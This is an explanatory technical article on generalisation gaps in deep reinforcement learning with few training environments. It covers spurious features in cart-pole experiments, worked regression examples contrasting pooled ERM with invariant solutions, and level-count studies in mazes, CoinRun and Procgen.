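# Generalisation gaps in deep reinforcement learning with few training environments, and the spurious correlations behind them

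## Environments, actor-critic agents and the generalisation gap

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. In deep reinforcement learning, neural networks choose the actions or predict their consequences. Such an agent can master the versions of a task it trained on and still fail on a version that looks almost the same to a person. The generalisation gap is the agent's average score on the training versions minus its average score on versions it has never encountered.

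The gap is often wide when the agent practises on only two or three versions. One cause is a spurious correlation, a pattern that links some input to success in the training versions but does not hold in others. Researchers have tried to remove such patterns with ideas from supervised learning, in which a program learns to predict known labels from examples.

For a long time, most work in deep reinforcement learning could not have detected a generalisation gap. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) points out that popular benchmarks, including the Atari video games, test an agent in the exact environment where it trained. By the time of *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Jeen, 2024), these agents were well known to rely on quirks of their training environment.

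### A pole on a cart

Balancing a pole on a cart is one of the oldest test problems in reinforcement learning, and it illustrates all the basic terms. The cart runs along a frictionless track, and the pole is attached to it by a free hinge. The agent must keep the pole from falling by pushing only the cart. In the widely used version documented on the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole* page, the state, which is the full description of the situation at one moment, consists of four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity.

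At each time step the agent receives an observation, which in this version is the state itself. It then takes an action, which is a push of fixed force to the left or right. The simulator computes the next state from the current state and the action, using a rule called the dynamics. It also gives the agent a reward, which is a single number, here 1 for every step. An attempt, or episode, ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart strays too far from the centre, or after 500 steps. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, so the highest possible return is 500.

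A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action, given the observation. "Always push towards the side to which the pole leans" is a policy, though a crude one. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected return. Most algorithms discount later rewards during this search, so that the quantity they maximise is

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37 per cent of an immediate one.

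An agent's observation can differ from the environment's state. In *dm_control*, Tassa, Tunyasuvunakool and colleagues (2020) describe a cart-pole with a four-dimensional state and a five-dimensional observation, because the software reports the pole's angle as a sine and a cosine. An observation can also leave out part of the state. If the agent sees only positions, it cannot tell from one observation whether the pole is rising or falling. Other observations include extra inputs, such as a background colour, a redundant sensor reading, or an environment identifier, which reveals which version of the task the agent is in. Many of the failures in this field begin with these extra inputs.

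The cart-pole of Tassa and colleagues also sets the scale for many later results. Each step earns between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the return lies between 0 and 1,000. A return of 1,000 is usually out of reach because the agent needs time to get into position, but Tassa and colleagues regard any return below 800 as clearly short of optimal. The pole starts near upright in the "balance" task and hanging down in "swingup", where the agent must first swing it up.

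### What the actor and the critic learn

An actor-critic agent has two learned parts, usually both neural networks. The actor is the policy, which takes in the observation and outputs an action. The critic predicts the return that will follow. Its predictions help train the actor but don't directly control the cart.

The critic learns by comparing successive predictions. Suppose it predicts a discounted return of 60 if the agent pushes left now. The agent pushes left and earns a reward of 1, and the critic predicts a return of 70 from the next situation. With γ = 0.99, the better-informed estimate is 1 + 0.99 × 70 = 70.3, so training moves the original prediction from 60 towards 70.3. After many such corrections, the critic's prediction for a push reflects a fall of the pole that the push causes much later. At the same time, training makes the actor more likely to choose actions with high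 predicted returns.

Two actor-critic algorithms recur throughout the experiments on generalisation. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou et al., 2018) describes one of them, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which stores past steps in a replay pool and trains the critic on random batches from it. The actor shifts towards actions for which the critic predicts a high return, and a bonus for randomness keeps it exploring. Because critics tend to overestimate returns, SAC trains two and uses the lower prediction.

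*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the other algorithm, PPO. It collects a batch of experience with the current policy, makes several passes of updates over that batch, and then collects a new one. The actor raises the probability of actions that turned out better than the critic had predicted and lowers it for those that turned out worse. A "clipping" rule removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, while training on one batch. For example, if an action starts with probability 0.5, there is no incentive to raise it past 0.6.

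### Families of environments and the gap between them

Here, an environment is one version of a task, with its own observations, dynamics or layout. Cart-poles with poles of different lengths are different environments, and so are two levels of a video game. Kirk and colleagues describe a family of environments using a variable called the context, which can be a random seed, a label or a list of physical parameters. The context stays fixed during an episode and determines everything about the environment except the set of available actions. To study generalisation, researchers train an agent on some contexts and test it on others. Zero-shot generalisation is the agent's performance in the test environments without further training.

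Write R(π, E) for the expected return of a policy π, averaged over a set E of environments. The generalisation gap is then

GenGap(π) = R(π, training environments) − R(π, unseen environments).

An agent that averages 850 on its training cart-poles and 300 on new ones has a gap of 550. But a small gap doesn't necessarily mean the agent is good. Kirk and colleagues observe that a policy that acts at random is likely to have a gap of zero, because it does equally badly everywhere. The gap is also misleading when the unseen environments are easier or harder than the training ones, or give rewards on a different scale. Suppose agent A scores 900 in training and 600 on unseen environments, while agent B scores 500 and 450. B has a much smaller gap, but A is still the better choice for most purposes. B might suit someone who above all needs performance in deployment to be predictable. Kirk and colleagues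 recommend reporting the gap alongside performance on unseen environments.

Generalising to new environments differs from generalising to new samples from known ones. A cart-pole agent's state consists of four numbers, and the agent almost never meets the same four twice, so even within a single environment it must handle states it has not seen. It usually has ample data for this. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (Lyle, 2022) warns that an agent may handle new observations from its training environments well and still fail catastrophically in a new environment. Testing the agent on new episodes in its training environments cannot reveal this weakness.

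This is because all the steps within an environment share its fixed properties, so together they count as one example of how environments differ. Suppose an agent trains on two carts, one with a half-metre pole and one with a one-metre pole, for 500,000 time steps each. The million steps show in detail how these two poles fall and which pushes balance them, but they give only two data points on how the right push depends on pole length. Infinitely many curves pass through two points, and one that fits both can be badly wrong at two metres. Another million steps on the same poles would fix the two points more precisely without adding a third.

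The same arithmetic applies to much larger experiments. In Procgen, a set of video games with automatically generated levels, the standard protocol that Kirk and colleagues describe allows 25 million time steps of training on 200 levels. The agent gets an average of 125,000 steps per level but has only 200 levels to generalise from. Lyle notes that agents typically train on orders of magnitude fewer environments than a standard supervised benchmark has data points, even where software can generate almost unlimited levels.

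A policy trained in few environments can still generalise. Haarnoja and colleagues used SAC to train a small four-legged robot for about two hours, only on flat ground. It then walked up and down a slope, pushed through an obstacle of wooden blocks and stepped down stairs. They credit SAC's bonus for randomness, which exposes the policy to varied situations during training, but the demonstration did not include a robot trained without the bonus. Whether a policy generalises depends on what changes between environments and which inputs the policy has learned to use.

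### Causal features, spurious features and interventions

A regular passenger at a bus stop notices that when the people on the bench stand up, the bus arrives within a minute. Their standing predicts the arrival well because they stand when they see the bus coming. Whether the bus has left the previous stop is a causal feature of its arrival, since a bus held there arrives late. Whether people are standing is a spurious feature, because it is correlated with the arrival at this stop without causing it, so the correlation can break.

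An intervention distinguishes causation from correlation by changing how one variable comes about while leaving the other mechanisms alone. If a street performer asks everyone on the bench at a bus stop to stand, the timetable and the traffic don't change, and the bus comes no sooner. In *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) describe this as the difference between seeing and doing. The probability of a bus given that people are standing, P(bus | standing), is high, but the probability given that someone has made them stand, P(bus | do(standing)), is no higher than at any other moment. Holding the bus at the previous stop is also an intervention, and it does delay the arrival.

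For an agent, a spurious feature is an input that correlates with reward or with good actions in the training environments but does not cause them. In new environments, that correlation can break. Lyle studies families in which all environments share one causal structure and differ only through interventions on spurious variables. Under that assumption, a relationship that stays the same across the training environments is probably causal, and Lyle argues that two or three environments can be enough to find it, whereas earlier experiments with standard agents had needed many thousands. This argument depends heavily on the assumption of shared structure. Kirk and colleagues note that without some assumption about what environments share, it is easy to construct families in which the training environments contain no useful information about the new ones.

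### Why pooled data does not discourage a spurious feature

The default method of supervised learning ignores the distinction between causes and correlates. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) takes n examples, each an input xᵢ with its correct label yᵢ, and a loss function ℓ that measures the error of a prediction, such as the squared difference. It selects the predictor f with the smallest average loss:

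minimise over f: (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ).

Nothing in this expression records the environment from which an example came. If environment e contributes nₑ of the n examples, the pooled loss equals

Σₑ (nₑ/n) × (average loss of f in environment e),

a weighted average in which a low loss in one environment can make up for a higher loss in another.

Suppose a passenger collects equal amounts of data at two bus stops and wants a single cue for whether a bus will come within the next minute. The cue "people are standing" is right 95 per cent of the time at stop A and 85 per cent at stop B. The cue "the bus has left the previous stop" is right 80 per cent of the time at both, because traffic varies. On the pooled data, the standing cue is wrong 10 per cent of the time and the previous-stop cue 20 per cent, so ERM selects the standing cue. The passenger then moves to stop C, which has no bench, so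 people always stand and the standing cue always predicts a bus. If a bus is due within the minute only 10 per cent of the time, the standing cue is right 10 per cent of the time, while the previous-stop cue, which is causal, is still right 80 per cent of the time.

Relying on standing is correct under ERM's objective, because it was the better cue in the pooled training data, and it would have been the better cue at stop C too if C had resembled A and B. The standing cue's accuracy fell from 95 to 85 per cent between the two training stops while the causal cue's held steady, which was a warning, but pooling averages this difference away. Invariant Risk Minimisation and Invariant Causal Prediction try to use such differences by looking for relationships that stay constant across environments. When both cues predict equally well in training, the ERM objective does not favour either, and the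 outcome depends on incidental factors such as which input the network can exploit more easily.

Standard reinforcement learning has the same problem. The SAC critic minimises an average squared error over the replay pool, which is ERM except that the labels depend partly on the critic's own predictions and shift as it learns. When the pool mixes steps from two environments, the loss is computed without regard to which environment each step came from. PPO likewise averages its objective over whatever batch the agent has collected. An input that helps to predict return in both training environments lowers the critic's error even if it has no causal role. In a cart-pole experiment with just two training environments, a standard agent came to depend on such an input.

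## Cart-pole with two training environments: a standard agent learns the wrong input

Zhang, Lyle and colleagues (2020), in *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs*, trained SAC on two versions of the cart-pole swing-up task and tested it on a third. All three versions had the same cart, pole and reward, and differed only in two extra inputs that the agent didn't need.

The "block MDPs" of the title are families of environments that follow this principle. A Markov decision process (MDP) is the standard way to describe a reinforcement learning task mathematically, in terms of its states, actions, dynamics and rewards. The environments in a block MDP share all of these and differ only in the observations that a given state produces. Zhang and colleagues have in mind cases such as moving a robot's sensors or changing the lighting in a room.

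### Two inputs the agent does not need

The task was cart-pole swing-up in dm_control, with its usual five-number observation. Zhang and colleagues added an environment identifier and a scaled copy of the last state variable, which in dm_control's standard ordering is the pole's angular velocity. They multiplied the copy by 1 in the first training environment, by 2 in the second and by 3 in the test environment.

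The agent needs the angular velocity, and the observation contains it twice. Zhang and colleagues point out that in the popular CartPole benchmark, the cart's position and the pole's angle are enough to predict the reward, but predicting the return also requires the two velocities. The agent will earn more when the pole is upright and still than when it is upright but swinging past.

Zhang and colleagues added Gaussian noise, N(0, 0.01), to the true reading and left the copy clean. In the usual notation 0.01 is the variance, so the noise typically shifts the reading by about 0.1. They added it to make the task harder by giving the agent a reason to use the copy.

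*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020), which uses the same kind of design on other simulated robots, puts it in a formula. The observation is

o = (s + ε, ηs′),

where s is the state, ε is the noise, s′ is the part of the state that the experimenters copy, and η is the factor 1, 2 or 3. The copying happens before the noise enters, so ηs′ is more informative about coming rewards than the noisy original. Its relation to the reward is not invariant, however, because η changes from one environment to the next.

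The published description leaves two details unclear. The first is how much of the state was copied. Zhang and colleagues' main text mentions copied "dimensions" in the plural, which suggests that they copied the whole state, but their appendix lists exactly two added numbers, one copy of the last state variable and one identifier. Lyle keeps both wordings in her thesis. The appendix is more specific and probably right, which would make seven inputs in all. The second is the identifier's value in the test environment, which neither the paper nor the thesis states. It could have been a new label or one repeated from training, and the running example below suggests that the choice could matter a good deal.

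### Training and result

The actor and the critic shared an encoder, a single linear layer that computed 50 weighted sums of the inputs in the observation. Setting the weights on the copy and the identifier to zero would have made the agent unaffected by any change in those inputs, but SAC's training objective has no term that favours this.

The replay pool could hold a million steps, and each update used a random batch of 1,024. In the workshop draft of the paper, *Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs* (2020), the learning curves end at about 140,000 steps. The pool therefore never filled, and plain SAC trained on old and new steps from both environments as a single dataset.

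Zhang and colleagues ran the experiment with ten random seeds. Plain SAC had a large generalisation gap, earning much less in the environment with factor 3 than in the two where it had trained. They also tested an invariant method on the same task, and it greatly reduced the gap. They report learning curves with the standard error shaded but no table of final returns, so the direction of the difference is more certain than its exact size.

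They then removed the noise, so that the true reading was as precise as the copy, but plain SAC failed again. Lyle calls this result intriguing. It needs explaining because the agent now had a perfect reading of the angular velocity that meant the same thing in all three environments.

The design rules out several common explanations of a generalisation gap. The test environment is no harder than the training environments, since the pole falls in the same way and the same pushes raise it, and rewards are on the same scale. A policy that ignores the two extra inputs would have the same expected return in all three environments, so its gap would be zero apart from chance. Changing the factor from 2 to 3 affects only the copy, so any resulting fall in return must come from the agent's use of the inputs that changed.

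There were two such inputs, though, and the experiment does not separate their effects. Zhang and colleagues report results for plain SAC with and without noise, but not with the copy alone or the identifier alone. They infer from the set-up that the agent attended to the copy, but they did not measure how its actions respond when only the copy changes.

### A regression problem with the same structure

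The example is an illustration with invented numbers, small enough to solve by hand. It has no actions or rewards. A predictor must estimate a state variable s, which has mean 0 and variance 1, from two inputs:

x = s + noise, where the noise has variance 0.1

z = k·s, where k depends on the environment.

Here x corresponds to the noisy true reading and z to the scaled copy. The factor k is 1 in the first training environment, 2 in the second and 3 in the test environment. Each training environment supplies half the training data.

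Take a linear predictor ax + bz. In an environment with factor k its output is (a + bk)s plus a times the noise, so its mean squared error is

(1 − a − bk)² + 0.1a².

ERM minimises the average of this error over k = 1 and k = 2. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations,

1.1a + 1.5b = 1

1.5a + 2.5b = 1.5,

and their solution is a = 0.5 and b = 0.3. The resulting predictor, 0.5x + 0.3z, has an error of 0.065 in the first environment and 0.035 in the second, which averages to 0.05. At k = 3 the error is 0.185.

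The best predictor that uses only x is x/1.1, or about 0.909x. Its error is about 0.091 in every environment because it does not depend on k. This is nearly twice the pooled solution's error on the training data, so ERM selects the pooled solution, even though that solution has twice the error of x/1.1 in the test environment.

The pooled solution puts weight on z because z contains no noise. It can't rely on z entirely, because z alone would need a weight of 1 when k = 1 and 1/2 when k = 2. The resulting estimate is 0.8s in the first environment and 1.1s in the second, plus a little noise. At k = 3 it becomes 1.4s. If s were the pole's angular velocity and an agent braked the pole in proportion to this estimate, it would brake 20 per cent too weakly in the first environment, 10 per cent too hard in the second and 40 per cent too hard in the test environment.

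The damage to an agent can be greater than the regression error suggests. In the regression problem, the distribution of s does not depend on the predictor's output. But a cart-pole agent that brakes too hard changes the next state, and after several such mistakes the pole may be moving in ways that were rare in training. The actor and the critic are then operating outside their training distribution, even on the inputs whose meaning has not changed.

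Using the copy to some extent is harmless or even helpful near the training environments. The pooled predictor beats x alone for any k between about 0.81 and 2.52. Outside that range its error grows with the square of k, reaching about 6.3 at k = 10. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in a linear experiment with three state variables, one of them spurious. They trained predictors on three environments and then forced the spurious variable to new values. The predictors got worse as the forced value grew, because any non-zero weight on that variable can make the error arbitrarily large.

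The weights also depend on how much data each environment supplies. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* points out that, in general, ERM's solution depends on the mix of environments, even when the causal relationship is the same in all of them. If nine-tenths of the data in the running example come from k = 1, the weights become about 0.41 on x and 0.5 on z. The training error falls to 0.041 and the error at k = 3 rises to 0.84. If all the data come from k = 1, ERM uses only z, with a weight of 1, which gives zero training error and an error of 4 at k = 3. The best predictor that uses only x is 0.909x under every mix.

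### What the environment identifier adds

Adding a second training environment reduced the error at k = 3 from 4 to 0.185, because no single weight on z works in both environments. An identifier for the environment undoes this benefit, because the predictor can then multiply z by a different factor, or gain, in each one. With a gain of 1 in the first and 1/2 in the second, the predictor recovers s exactly, so the training error is zero and x is no longer useful.

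A linear predictor could not do this. It can only add a multiple of the label to its output, and since the label is uncorrelated with s, the best multiple is zero. The label becomes useful when it changes how the predictor uses z, which requires something close to multiplication, and neural networks can approximate that. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the encoder is linear, but the actor and the critic have nonlinear layers after it.

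The training data determine the gain only for labels 1 and 2. The correct gain at k = 3 is 1/3. The table gives four rules for choosing the gain, all of which fit the training data perfectly.

| Gain used in the test environment | Value | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct rule, 1/k | 1/3 | s | 0 |
| The gain of the second environment | 1/2 | 1.5s | 0.25 |
| A straight line through the two training gains | 0 | 0 | 1 |
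| The gain of the first environment | 1 | 3s | 4 |

The straight line is a natural choice, since the gain falls by 1/2 from label 1 to label 2 and another fall of 1/2 takes it to 0. The predictor then outputs 0 for every state, and its error equals the whole variance of s. A cart-pole agent in this position would act as if the pole never turned, and its perfect training score would not reveal the problem.

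The last row covers the case where the test environment reuses the label of the first training environment. The detail missing from the paper matters because an agent that worked like this predictor would fail to very different degrees depending on whether the test label was new, a repeat of the first training label or a repeat of the second.

A nonlinear predictor can infer the environment even without an explicit identifier. Suppose z = 2. Then s is 2 if k = 1 and 1 if k = 2. If x reads 1.9, s is very probably 2, since the noise would have to be unusually large for s to be 1. The predictor can therefore compare z with x to identify the environment and choose the gain. It uses x mainly for this purpose and takes the precise value from z. This is easier when x is less noisy. Removing the identifier from the observation would not guarantee that an agent stops behaving differently in each training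 environment.

### Why the failure can survive without noise

The size of the noise turns out to matter in an unexpected way. For noise of variance v, the pooled linear weights in the running example are

a = 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.5v) and b = 1.5v / (0.25 + 2.5v).

With v = 0.01, the value Zhang and colleagues used, the weight on the copy is about 0.05, and the error at k = 3 is about 0.014, compared with 0.010 for x alone. With v = 0, the weight on the copy is exactly zero, which is the causal solution. Noise of the experiment's size would therefore add little error to a linear predictor without an identifier. Plain SAC failed both with and without noise, so the noise is unlikely to be the main reason for its failure.

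The identifier is a better explanation. When x is exact, the predictor has zero error if a + b = 1 in the first environment and a + 2b = 1 in the second. Without an identifier, one pair of weights has to satisfy both equations, and the only solution is a = 1, b = 0. With an identifier, the predictor can use a separate pair in each environment, and infinitely many pairs satisfy each equation, including one that uses only x and one that uses only z.

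Since ERM does not favour any of these solutions, which one the predictor learns depends on the training procedure. Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, repeatedly adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error, and it changes a weight faster when the corresponding input is larger. In the second environment z is twice as large as x, so its weight grows twice as fast. Starting from zero, gradient descent reaches a = 0.5 and b = 0.5 in the first environment and a = 0.2 and b = 0.4 in the second. At k = 3, the second pair would give an estimate of 1.4s, with an error of 0.16, and the first pair would give 2s, with an error of 1. Using x alone fits the training data equally well and would have no error at k = 3.

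Zhang and colleagues used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight, so the exact split would differ. The copy would still get some of the weight, because raising its weight also reduces the error at the start of training. This account fits the noise-free result, but it is still a hypothesis about what happened inside SAC. If the linear analysis is a good guide, removing the identifier should shrink the noise-free failure, unless the network infers the environment from the ratio of the two readings.

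### Evidence from other small tasks

Two later experiments suggest that the failure does not depend on this particular combination of inputs and algorithm. *Towards Causal Model-Based Policy Optimization* (2025) trained SAC on a task whose state consists of two variables, X and Z, with no environment label. Z is correlated with the reward but does not cause it. Plain SAC quickly reached high rewards and did equally well in tests that resembled training. Its rewards fell significantly under a moderate shift from the training conditions, and further under a large one. An agent that used a causal model of the task maintained its rewards under the moderate shift, which indicates that the shifted task was still solvable.

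A third agent in that experiment did worst. It learned a model of the environment from its data and trained on extra experience simulated with that model. Z was spuriously correlated with the reward in the data, so the model included a false influence of Z on the reward, and the simulated experience reproduced it. The agent's policy failed catastrophically under the large shift.

*Invariant Causal Imitation Learning for Generalizable Policies* (2023) studies the problem in behaviour cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce an expert's actions by supervised learning, without rewards. The experiment used cart-pole with added noise variables, whose multiplicative factors differed between environments, and gave the learner between 1 and 20 expert episodes from each training environment. The policies then ran for 300 new episodes in one of the training environments, and also ran in a test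 environment with different factors. The cloned policy relied on the spurious correlations and failed to generalise beyond its training environments, while a policy trained with a method designed to find invariant relationships learned to depend on the true state variables. Behaviour cloning has no critic, no replay pool that changes during training and no exploration, so none of these is necessary for the failure.

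All of these tasks are artificial because the experimenters added the spurious feature themselves. They knew its exact relation to the state, made it easy to use and chose a test in which that relation no longer held. This makes the failure easy to interpret, but it is little evidence of how often agents meet such inputs in practice. Something similar could happen on a robot with two speed sensors, one noisy and one precise, if a technician recalibrated the precise one or changed its units. The engineers would probably know about the precise sensor, though, and could remove it or correct its scale. A background texture or the layout of a room is harder to isolate because it is spread over thousands of pixels, and dropping any single input would not remove it.

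The test also extrapolates, because a factor of 3 lies outside the range from 1 to 2. In the running example, a new environment with k = 1.5 would produce only a small error. The straight line through the two gains gives 0.75 instead of the correct 0.67, and the resulting error is about 0.016, compared with 0.091 for x alone. Zhang and colleagues did not report a test at an intermediate factor, so their result does not show whether SAC would have performed well at one.

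More training environments would help in some cases. Suppose the training factors are the whole numbers from 1 to N, each environment's label equals its factor, and the test factor is N + 1. A predictor that extends a straight line through the last two gains has an error of 1 when N = 2, about 0.11 when N = 3 and about 0.0005 when N = 10. But a predictor that fits a polynomial of degree N − 1 through all the gains has an error of exactly 1 for every N. Both fit the training environments perfectly, so the benefit of extra environments depends on how the predictor extrapolates beyond the training factors.

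These calculations also assume that the labels are ordered and vary with the factor. In a video game, a level's label is often the random seed that generated it. Level 201 may be no more similar to level 200 than to level 7, so the labels give no basis for extrapolating. An agent that has learned a separate response to each training level then has no way to tell which one to use in a new level.

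## Mazes, CoinRun and Procgen: how many levels standard agents need

Games that generate their levels from random seeds can supply as many training environments as an experimenter wants. From 2018 onwards, several groups used such games to measure how the generalisation gap changes as the number of training levels grows from ten to many thousands. In most games, the gap nearly closed only with thousands of training levels.

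### Mazes with 10 to 10,000 levels

Zhang, Vinyals and colleagues (2018), in *A Study on Overfitting in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained actor-critic agents in small grid mazes. This is a different group from the one that ran the cart-pole experiment. The agent collects objects with positive rewards and avoids those with negative rewards, and the best possible score in every maze is 2.1. Each agent trained on 10, 100, 1,000 or 10,000 mazes for up to a billion steps, while a separate process repeatedly tested it on mazes outside the training set.

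The best agents reached the maximum training score with every size of training set. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in an image. Agents with these networks averaged −0.1 on unseen mazes of the simplest type after training on 10 mazes, 1.2 after 100, 2.0 after 1,000 and 2.1 after 10,000. Scores can fall below zero because agents lose a point if they run out of time.

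To find out how much an agent could memorise, the experimenters randomly flipped the sign of each object's reward in the training mazes. Each maze kept the same flips every time it appeared, so an agent could memorise them. At a flipping probability of one half, there was no general rule to learn. Agents trained on 1,000 such mazes still scored 2.0 in training, but about −0.1 or −0.2 on unseen mazes. With 10,000 mazes, the training score dropped to about 1.2, which suggests that the networks were running out of capacity.

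At the time, many researchers tested agents in the same environments they were trained in, adding some randomness to catch memorisation. One method, "sticky actions", makes the game repeat the agent's previous action with a set probability, such as 25 per cent. Zhang and colleagues found that agents that failed on new mazes still scored well on their training mazes under sticky actions, random starting positions or both. Adding this randomness during training improved test scores only a little. An agent can evidently memorise a maze well enough to recover from small disturbances.

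Generalisation also depended on the type of network. Fully connected networks, which treat each position in the image separately, matched convolutional ones in training on ordinary mazes but did worse on unseen ones, scoring 1.6 against 2.0 after training on 1,000 mazes. Larger convolutional networks could memorise random rewards at least as well as the fully connected ones and still generalised better, so the ability to memorise does not by itself prevent generalisation. It helps if the network's structure suits the game, and convolution suits these mazes because an object is worth the same wherever it lies.

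### CoinRun

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin at the right end without hitting an obstacle. The coin is the only reward. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues designed the game for *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) so that PPO could learn to play nearly all its levels if trained on enough of them. They trained agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels and on an unlimited supply, and repeated the experiment five times. The table gives the percentage of levels solved by a three-layer convolutional network and by a deeper one. The gaps, in percentage points, are calculated from unrounded scores.

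| Training levels | Three-layer: training | Three-layer: unseen | Gap | Deeper: training | Deeper: unseen | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 32.7 | 99.4 | 66.6 | 32.8 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 27.3 | 99.2 | 80.3 | 18.9 |
| 1,000 | 95.7 | 72.5 | 23.2 | 97.7 | 84.8 | 12.9 |
| 2,000 | 92.7 | 75.6 | 17.1 | 97.8 | 90.9 | 6.9 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 11.8 | 97.7 | 95.9 | 1.8 |
| 8,000 | 88.9 | 84.0 | 4.9 | 98.1 | 97.3 | 0.8 |
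| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 1.7 | 98.0 | 97.8 | 0.3 |
| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 0.8 | 98.1 | 98.3 | −0.2 |

The deeper network's gap nearly closes at about 4,000 levels, while the three-layer network needs about 16,000. The three-layer network's gap narrows partly because its training score falls from 99 to 89 per cent.

Every agent trained for 256 million time steps, so longer training does not explain the improvement. An agent with 100 levels averaged 2.56 million steps on each. The agent with an unlimited supply played about 2 million levels for an average of about 128 steps each, roughly a single attempt, and solved far more of the unseen levels than the agent with 100.

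Two other games show how much the number of levels needed depends on the task. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the 9 × 9 patch of cells around it and must remember where it has been. After training on 16,000 mazes, agents solved 99 per cent of the training mazes but 87 per cent of new ones, and the gap fell below one percentage point only at 64,000 mazes. In CoinRun-Platforms, a harder game with several coins per level, agents trained on 6,400 levels scored 11.7 on those levels and 11.4 on new ones. Both scores rose to about 16 with unlimited training levels, so the small gap at 6,400 did not mean that the agent had mastered the game.

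When agents trained on only 500 CoinRun levels, some standard techniques from supervised learning raised test scores, including penalising large weights and covering parts of the image with random coloured patches. Making the agent's actions more random during training helped more than any of these. That seems to conflict with the maze results, in which added randomness did little. Cobbe and colleagues expected the benefit to vary a lot between games.

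### Procgen

Procgen extends this design to 16 games, including a version of CoinRun. In *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019) trained PPO for 200 million steps on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels of each game. In almost all the games, agents with small training sets did much worse on new levels, and closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. In many games, the training score also rose once the set was large enough. Cobbe and colleagues explain that a varied set contains easy levels, which teach the agent skills that help with harder levels.

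Because such large experiments require a lot of computation, Cobbe and colleagues recommend 500 training levels for the standard test, or 200 in an easier mode. These numbers are near the point where generalisation begins, which leaves room for better algorithms to score higher. Larger networks improved test scores, as they had in CoinRun.

Another experiment gave the agent the same sequence of levels in every episode, as older video-game benchmarks do. The agent advanced whenever it finished a level, and it rarely got beyond the twentieth. In most games it became competent at the first several levels. The experimenters then tested it on random sequences of levels, and its scores showed that it had learned almost nothing about the game's levels in general.

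The gap persists despite several attempts to remove it. In 2021, a method called IDAAC, trained on 200 levels per game, set a record on unseen Procgen levels with an average score 64 per cent above PPO's. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps for PPO in all 16 games. In *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao (2025) calls poor generalisation to new environments the main obstacle to using reinforcement learning in the real world.

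### What game agents respond to on the screen

The level counts show how large the gap is but not which inputs cause it. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, looked for those inputs in *Sonic the Hedgehog*, a game that rewards the character for progress, mostly to the right. They trained agents on 47 levels up to a reward of 5,000 and tested them on 11 others. Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output, showed that the agents depended strongly on the scoreboard and timer in the corner. They also responded to clouds and background textures, which slide backwards as the character moves forwards.

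All of these are spurious features. An agent that saw only the scoreboard still mastered the training levels, reaching a reward of 5,000. When the experimenters covered the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training, the average test reward rose from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. The standard deviation between runs was about 40.

Covering the scoreboard changes only one input, so it gives fairly direct evidence that the scoreboard did harm. But the effect was small, and even the better agent earned only 1,250 on the test levels, compared with 5,000 in training. The experiment does not show how much of the remaining gap was due to spurious features, because other misleading features such as the clouds were still visible and the test levels also had different layouts.

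To separate the two, Song and colleagues kept the dynamics fixed and varied only the observation:

observation in level θ = (f(s), g_θ(s)),

where s is the true state, f is a transformation common to all levels, and g_θ is one that changes with the level. This generalises the cart-pole experiment with its hand-added inputs. Either part may contain enough information to act well in training, but only f(s) keeps its meaning in a new level. In one version, PPO trained on 10 levels of simple control tasks, with 30 numbers from f and 100 from g_θ. Agents overfitted although the physics never changed. Wider or deeper networks often narrowed the gap, and the same held for linear control with distractors.

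A further test hid f(s), so that an agent could succeed only by memorising each level's transformation. The three-layer network from the CoinRun experiments could memorise 30 levels but not 50. The deeper network could memorise 2 but not 5, and a still larger one could not memorise even 2. In CoinRun, the largest of these networks generalises best and the three-layer network worst. Although the larger networks have more parameters, their structure seems to steer training away from memorised solutions in this kind of task. The maze results suggest that this does not hold for every task, since the larger convolutional networks there were good at both memorising and generalising.

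These tests used simple, artificial observations. Zhang (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, found that agents overfit more when they observed natural images.

### The critic's incentive to recognise levels

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trace an actor's sensitivity to a game's background to the critic, since the actor itself could ignore the background. Their example comes from Ninja, a Procgen game in which the character earns 10 points for reaching a goal that is always to the right. Two levels start with the same arrangement of platforms and bombs, one on a black background and the other on blue. The best action is the same in both, but a PPO agent needs 24 steps to finish the black level and 50 to finish the blue one.

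Because of discounting, the start of the shorter level has a higher value. With γ = 0.999, the usual setting for Procgen, the two values are about 9.8 and 9.5. A critic that cannot distinguish the levels does best to predict the average, which is off by about 0.13 for each level, while one that uses the background colour can predict both values exactly. The screen shows only part of the level, so the distance to the goal is not visible and the critic has to identify the level instead. The colour is a spurious feature because repainting the background would not move the goal.

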